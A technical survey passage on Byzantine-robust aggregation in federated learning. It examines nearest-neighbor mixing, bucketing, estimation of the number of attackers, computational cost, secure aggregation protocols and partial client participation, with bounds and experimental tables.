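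Bucketing needs an upper estimate of δ to choose the bucket size, and NNM needs one of f to choose how many neighbors to average. Write $\hat f$ for the server's estimate. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, from October 2025, extends NNM's guarantee to any $\hat f\ge f$. With an (f, κ)-robust rule, the mixed coefficient is at most

$$\frac{12\hat f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

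The constant 12 can be lowered to 8, its value when the estimate is correct. Let N be the set of $n-\hat f$ updates nearest to a pivot, and let B be the set of honest updates outside N, which has at most $\hat f$ members. The average of N differs from the honest mean by |B|/(n − f) times the difference between a weighted average over N and the plain average over B. No update in N is farther from the pivot than any in B, so the earlier argument for NNM still applies, with $\hat f$ in place of f in the numerator.

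With either constant, preparing for four times as many attackers as there are makes the bound four times as large. Suppose all 100 clients are honest, 90 send 0, and ten with rare data send 1, so the honest mean is 0.1. With $\hat f=1$, the group of 99 vectors around each 0 contains nine ones, and the median of the mixed vectors is 9/99, or 0.091. With $\hat f=5$ the median is 0.053. With $\hat f=10$ it is 0, so the ten honest clients with rare data have no effect on the result.

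The paper's lower bound on the coefficient means that no other rule avoids this drawback entirely. In training, gradient descent with a rule built to withstand $\hat f$ attackers can therefore have an average squared gradient of at least $\hat f G^2/(n-f-\hat f)$, even if the Byzantine clients follow the protocol.

The paper's experiments used the trimmed mean without mixing, on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients. The Byzantine clients sent random noise. The table shows accuracy in percent. A Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 means the clients' data is very different, and 10 means it is similar.

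| Estimate $\hat f$ | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.61 | 80.24 | 10.01 | 10.01 |
| 3 | 51.87 | 78.28 | 11.46 | 25.70 |
| 4 | 48.47 | 77.93 | 54.58 | 75.80 |
| 7 | 43.38 | 77.87 | 43.69 | 74.02 |

Overestimating costs little when clients hold similar data and up to 22 points when they don't. Underestimating by one is disastrous in both cases.

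NNM can cause this failure in rules that don't otherwise have it. Each group has $n-\hat f$ members, but only n − f clients are honest, so every group must contain at least $f-\hat f$ attackers, however far away they are. If the server estimates five attackers among 100 clients, but there are six and they all send the same huge vector, every average of 95 updates includes at least one copy of it. The attackers can then move all 100 mixed vectors as far as they like, and no later rule can undo it. Without mixing, the geometric median would have tolerated 49 attackers.

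Bucketing tolerates a larger underestimate of the number of attackers when the buckets are small. For five attackers among 100 clients, the best bucket size is four, which gives 25 buckets, and most of them stay clean even with 12 attackers. With the largest permitted size, nine, six attackers can remove that clean majority. NNM can also tolerate 12 attackers if the server sets $\hat f=12$, but this makes the bound 2.4 times as large.

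### Running time

NNM takes on the order of dn² operations for n updates with d parameters each, because the server measures the distance between every pair of updates. Allouah and colleagues point out that Krum and MultiKrum take the same order of operations. The coordinate-wise median takes only on the order of dn, so NNM accounts for most of the running time when the two are combined. Bucketing also takes on the order of dn operations, and it shortens the aggregation that follows.

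The table assumes that 10% of clients are Byzantine and that buckets hold two updates.

| Work per round | 100 clients | 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| NNM: distances between updates | 4,950 | about 50 million |
| NNM: vector additions for the averages | 9,000 | 90 million |
| Bucketing: vector additions, at most | 100 | 10,000 |
| Krum after NNM: distances | 4,950 | about 50 million |
| Krum after bucketing: distances | 1,225 | about 12.5 million |

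With a model of ten million parameters and a processor that performs 10¹³ operations per second, NNM needs about 0.02 seconds per round for 100 clients and four minutes for 10,000, since computing each distance takes about three operations per parameter. Bucketing needs about 0.01 seconds even for 10,000 clients. These figures exclude the time to move data, which matters with 10,000 clients because their updates occupy 400 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. For a few hundred clients, NNM's computing time is rarely a reason to avoid it, but for 10,000, four minutes per round adds up to almost three days over a thousand rounds.

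### Does the guarantee survive approximate neighbors?

Allouah and colleagues suggest approximate neighbor search to save time. Tao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, develop a version based on random projection. Each client compresses its update to order n log n numbers, using a random matrix shared by all clients, and sends both the full and compressed versions. The server compares the compressed versions to find neighbors, then averages the neighbors' full updates.

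Tao and colleagues give the server's computation as order n³ log n, independent of d, but that covers only the search for neighbors. The server still has to average full vectors, which for 10,000 clients means 90 million vector additions. Even if the search took no time, NNM would be less than three times as fast here. The server could instead sum all the updates once and, for each client, subtract the 1,000 updates farthest from that client's. But if an attacker sends an enormous number, floating-point rounding erases the honest clients' digits from the total.

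Small errors in the distances weaken the guarantee only slightly. If the search estimates every squared distance to within 10%, an attacker admitted to a group may have a true squared distance up to 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, times that of an excluded honest client. The pivot argument then gives a factor of about 8.9f/(n − f) instead of 8f/(n − f).

But random projection preserves distances only between vectors chosen without knowledge of the matrix, and the Byzantine clients know the matrix. They can take the honest mean and add a huge vector that the matrix maps to zero. The result has the same compressed version as the honest mean, so it will usually enter most honest groups, and the full vector then moves their averages without limit. An attacker could also send a compressed vector that doesn't match its full one. To keep the guarantee, the server would have to draw the matrix after all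 updates have arrived and compress them itself. With a dense matrix this can take longer than computing the exact distances, so the server would need a fast structured projection.

In experiments with ten clients, two of them Byzantine, approximate and exact mixing differed by at most about three percentage points under five standard attacks. None of these attacks exploits the projection. In tests with up to 200 clients, the time per round grew much more slowly with projection than without it.

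### Finding neighbors among hidden updates

An update can reveal a lot about the data used to compute it. Secure aggregation therefore lets the server learn only a sum of updates. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random vector, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own. Each masked update looks random, but the masks cancel in the sum. NNM can't run on that sum because it needs the distances between individual updates.

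Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, designed a protocol that computes these distances without showing the server the updates. It starts with secret sharing. Each client rounds its gradient $g_i$ to integers in a finite field and hides it in a polynomial with random coefficients,

$$P_i(x)=g_i+x\,r_{i,1}+\dots+x^z r_{i,z}.$$

It sends each of the other clients the value of this polynomial at a different point. Any z clients that pool their values learn nothing about $g_i$.

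1. For each pair of gradients, every client computes the squared distance between the two values it holds, adds shared randomness and sends the result to the server. These results lie on a polynomial of degree 2z whose value at zero is the true squared distance.
2. The server reconstructs all the distances, correcting false answers from Byzantine clients, and picks each update's neighbors.
3. The server retrieves the sum of each group by private information retrieval, a technique for querying stored data without revealing which items the query concerns. Clients therefore don't learn who the neighbors are. They also add a common random vector beforehand, so the server sees only a masked sum.
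4. The server splits each masked sum into new shares. The clients remove the mask and now hold shares of the mixed vectors.
5. The clients compute distances between the mixed vectors in the same way. The server runs Krum or MultiKrum on these distances and retrieves only the result.

Nearest-neighbor mixing (NNM) makes Krum more private in this protocol because the server opens an average over n − f clients instead of one client's gradient. Rules that compare coordinates, such as the trimmed mean, don't fit into the protocol because it reveals only distances.

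Those distances still leak information. Together, the pairwise distances determine the arrangement of the updates up to shifts, rotations and reflections, so the server can tell, for example, which hospitals have similar data. The privacy guarantee also assumes that the server doesn't collude with any client.

The protocol tolerates fewer attackers than NNM alone. Reconstructing a polynomial of degree 2z despite f false values takes 2(z + f) + 1 answers, and checking the original shares requires n > 3f. The full condition is

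$$n>\max\{3f,\;2(z+f)\}.$$

With 100 clients, at most 33 may be Byzantine, and then only 16 may pool what they know. With ten Byzantine clients, 39 may.

Communication is the larger overhead, at order dn² per client for n clients and d parameters. With 100 clients and ten million parameters, that is about 400 gigabytes per client per round, ignoring constant factors. Two earlier private schemes without mixing need order dn or less.

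Egger and Bitar reduce d instead. Each client measures how its loss changes along a few random directions shared by all clients, and sends only those numbers. To fine-tune a language model with 355 million parameters, they used five directions per step and 15 clients, so dn² becomes 5 × 15², or about 1,100. The gradient estimates are much noisier, and training took 20,000 steps.

They also tested a simple digit classifier with 40 clients, ten of them Byzantine, using the rounded gradients the protocol needs. NNM raised Krum's accuracy from 23.5% to 52.2% under the tuned Fall of Empires attack and from 62.1% to 89.7% against wrong labels. NNM therefore still helps when gradients are rounded, although 52% is poor accuracy for this task.

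### Do bucket sums suit secure aggregation better?

With bucketing, the server needs only the sum of each bucket, not the distances between individual updates. It can run ordinary secure aggregation separately within each bucket, then apply any robust rule to the results. Clients exchange masks only with the other members of their bucket.

The privacy this gives depends on the bucket size. In a bucket of two, a client that colludes with the server can subtract its own update from the sum and recover its partner's. If ten of 100 clients collude, an honest client has a 10% chance of being paired with one of them in any given round and a 99.5% chance of this happening at least once in 50 rounds. If one client in a pair drops out, the sum is just the other client's update, so the server has to discard it to protect that client.

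Reshuffling leaks information even without collusion. If updates stayed the same from round to round, the server could usually solve for every individual update in a large group using the pair sums from three random pairings. Real updates change, but momentum vectors change slowly, so sums from nearby rounds can still narrow down what each client sent. Keeping the buckets fixed would stop this leak but bring back the repeated errors that reshuffling is meant to average out.

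Larger buckets hide each client's update better, but the best bucket size for the geometric median falls from 22 when 1% of clients are attackers to 2 when 10% are. Masking also requires the server to announce the buckets before clients send their updates, so attackers can tailor theirs to the partition.

### When only some clients report

Usually only some clients take part in each round, because phones go offline and a server with many clients asks only some of them for an update. Even if attackers are a small minority overall, they can be a majority in a single round. If the server uses one client per round, training stays safe only if every chosen client is honest. If 1% of clients are attackers, the chance of this is 37% over 100 rounds and 0.004% over 1,000.

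Bucketing makes the problem worse. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine and the server samples ten clients each round. Attackers make up at least half of the sample in about one round in 40. If the server groups the sampled clients into buckets of two, at least half of the buckets contain an attacker in about one round in four.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, show how large a sample prevents this. Suppose the server samples $\hat n$ clients per round and its rule tolerates $\hat f$ attackers among them, with $f/n<\hat f/\hat n<1/2$. The sample contains at most $\hat f$ attackers in all T rounds with probability at least p if

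$$\hat n\ge\min\left\{n,\;\frac{\ln\frac{T}{1-p}}{D(\hat f/\hat n,\;f/n)}\right\},\qquad D(a,b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

D measures how unlikely a share of a is when the true share is b. With 10% attackers, 1,000 rounds and p = 99%, about 25 clients per round are enough for a rule that tolerates any minority. With buckets of two, the tolerated share falls to a quarter, so the required sample grows to about 130 clients per round.

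NNM can use the sample of 25, but the server has to set $\hat f$ for the worst round. It must prepare for 12 attackers when the average sample contains 2.5, and this overestimate hurts the result in almost every round. With 260 clients per round, it would need to prepare for only 20% attackers. In the 2024 analysis, the error that remains after long training is proportional to $\hat f/\hat n$, so the larger sample is worthwhile up to a point.

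Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, avoid the bad samples by keeping every client's last momentum vector on the server. If each client reports with probability p and α is the momentum setting, the server updates all n vectors in every round:

$$m_i^t=(1-\alpha p)\,m_i^{t-1}+\begin{cases}\alpha\,g_i^t&\text{if client } i \text{ reports},\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

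The robust rule, with any mixing step before it, then receives all n vectors, so the attackers' share is δ in every round regardless of who reported. The old vectors are still useful estimates if the model moves slowly, so the convergence theorem limits the step size to an amount proportional to p. In the experiments, with 20% Byzantine clients and 10% participation, the method reached the best accuracy while existing methods failed.

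NNM takes less computation here than it would with full participation. The stored vectors of clients that did not report all shrink by the same factor, and so do the distances between them. The server therefore needs to recompute distances only for pairs that include a client that reported, which is 19% of pairs at 10% participation. However, storing a separate vector for every client takes 40 terabytes for a million phones and ten million parameters. It also conflicts with secure aggregation, which hides those vectors from the server.

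Clipping can also limit the damage a hostile majority does in one round. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, proves that training can be Byzantine-robust under partial participation if the server clips gradient differences. Clients send the change in their gradient since the previous model. If the loss is smooth and the model has moved only a little, honest changes are small, so the server can shorten any larger one without harming honest clients. Otsuka and colleagues object that an earlier version, from 2024, is inefficient for deep learning because it needs large batches or full gradients.
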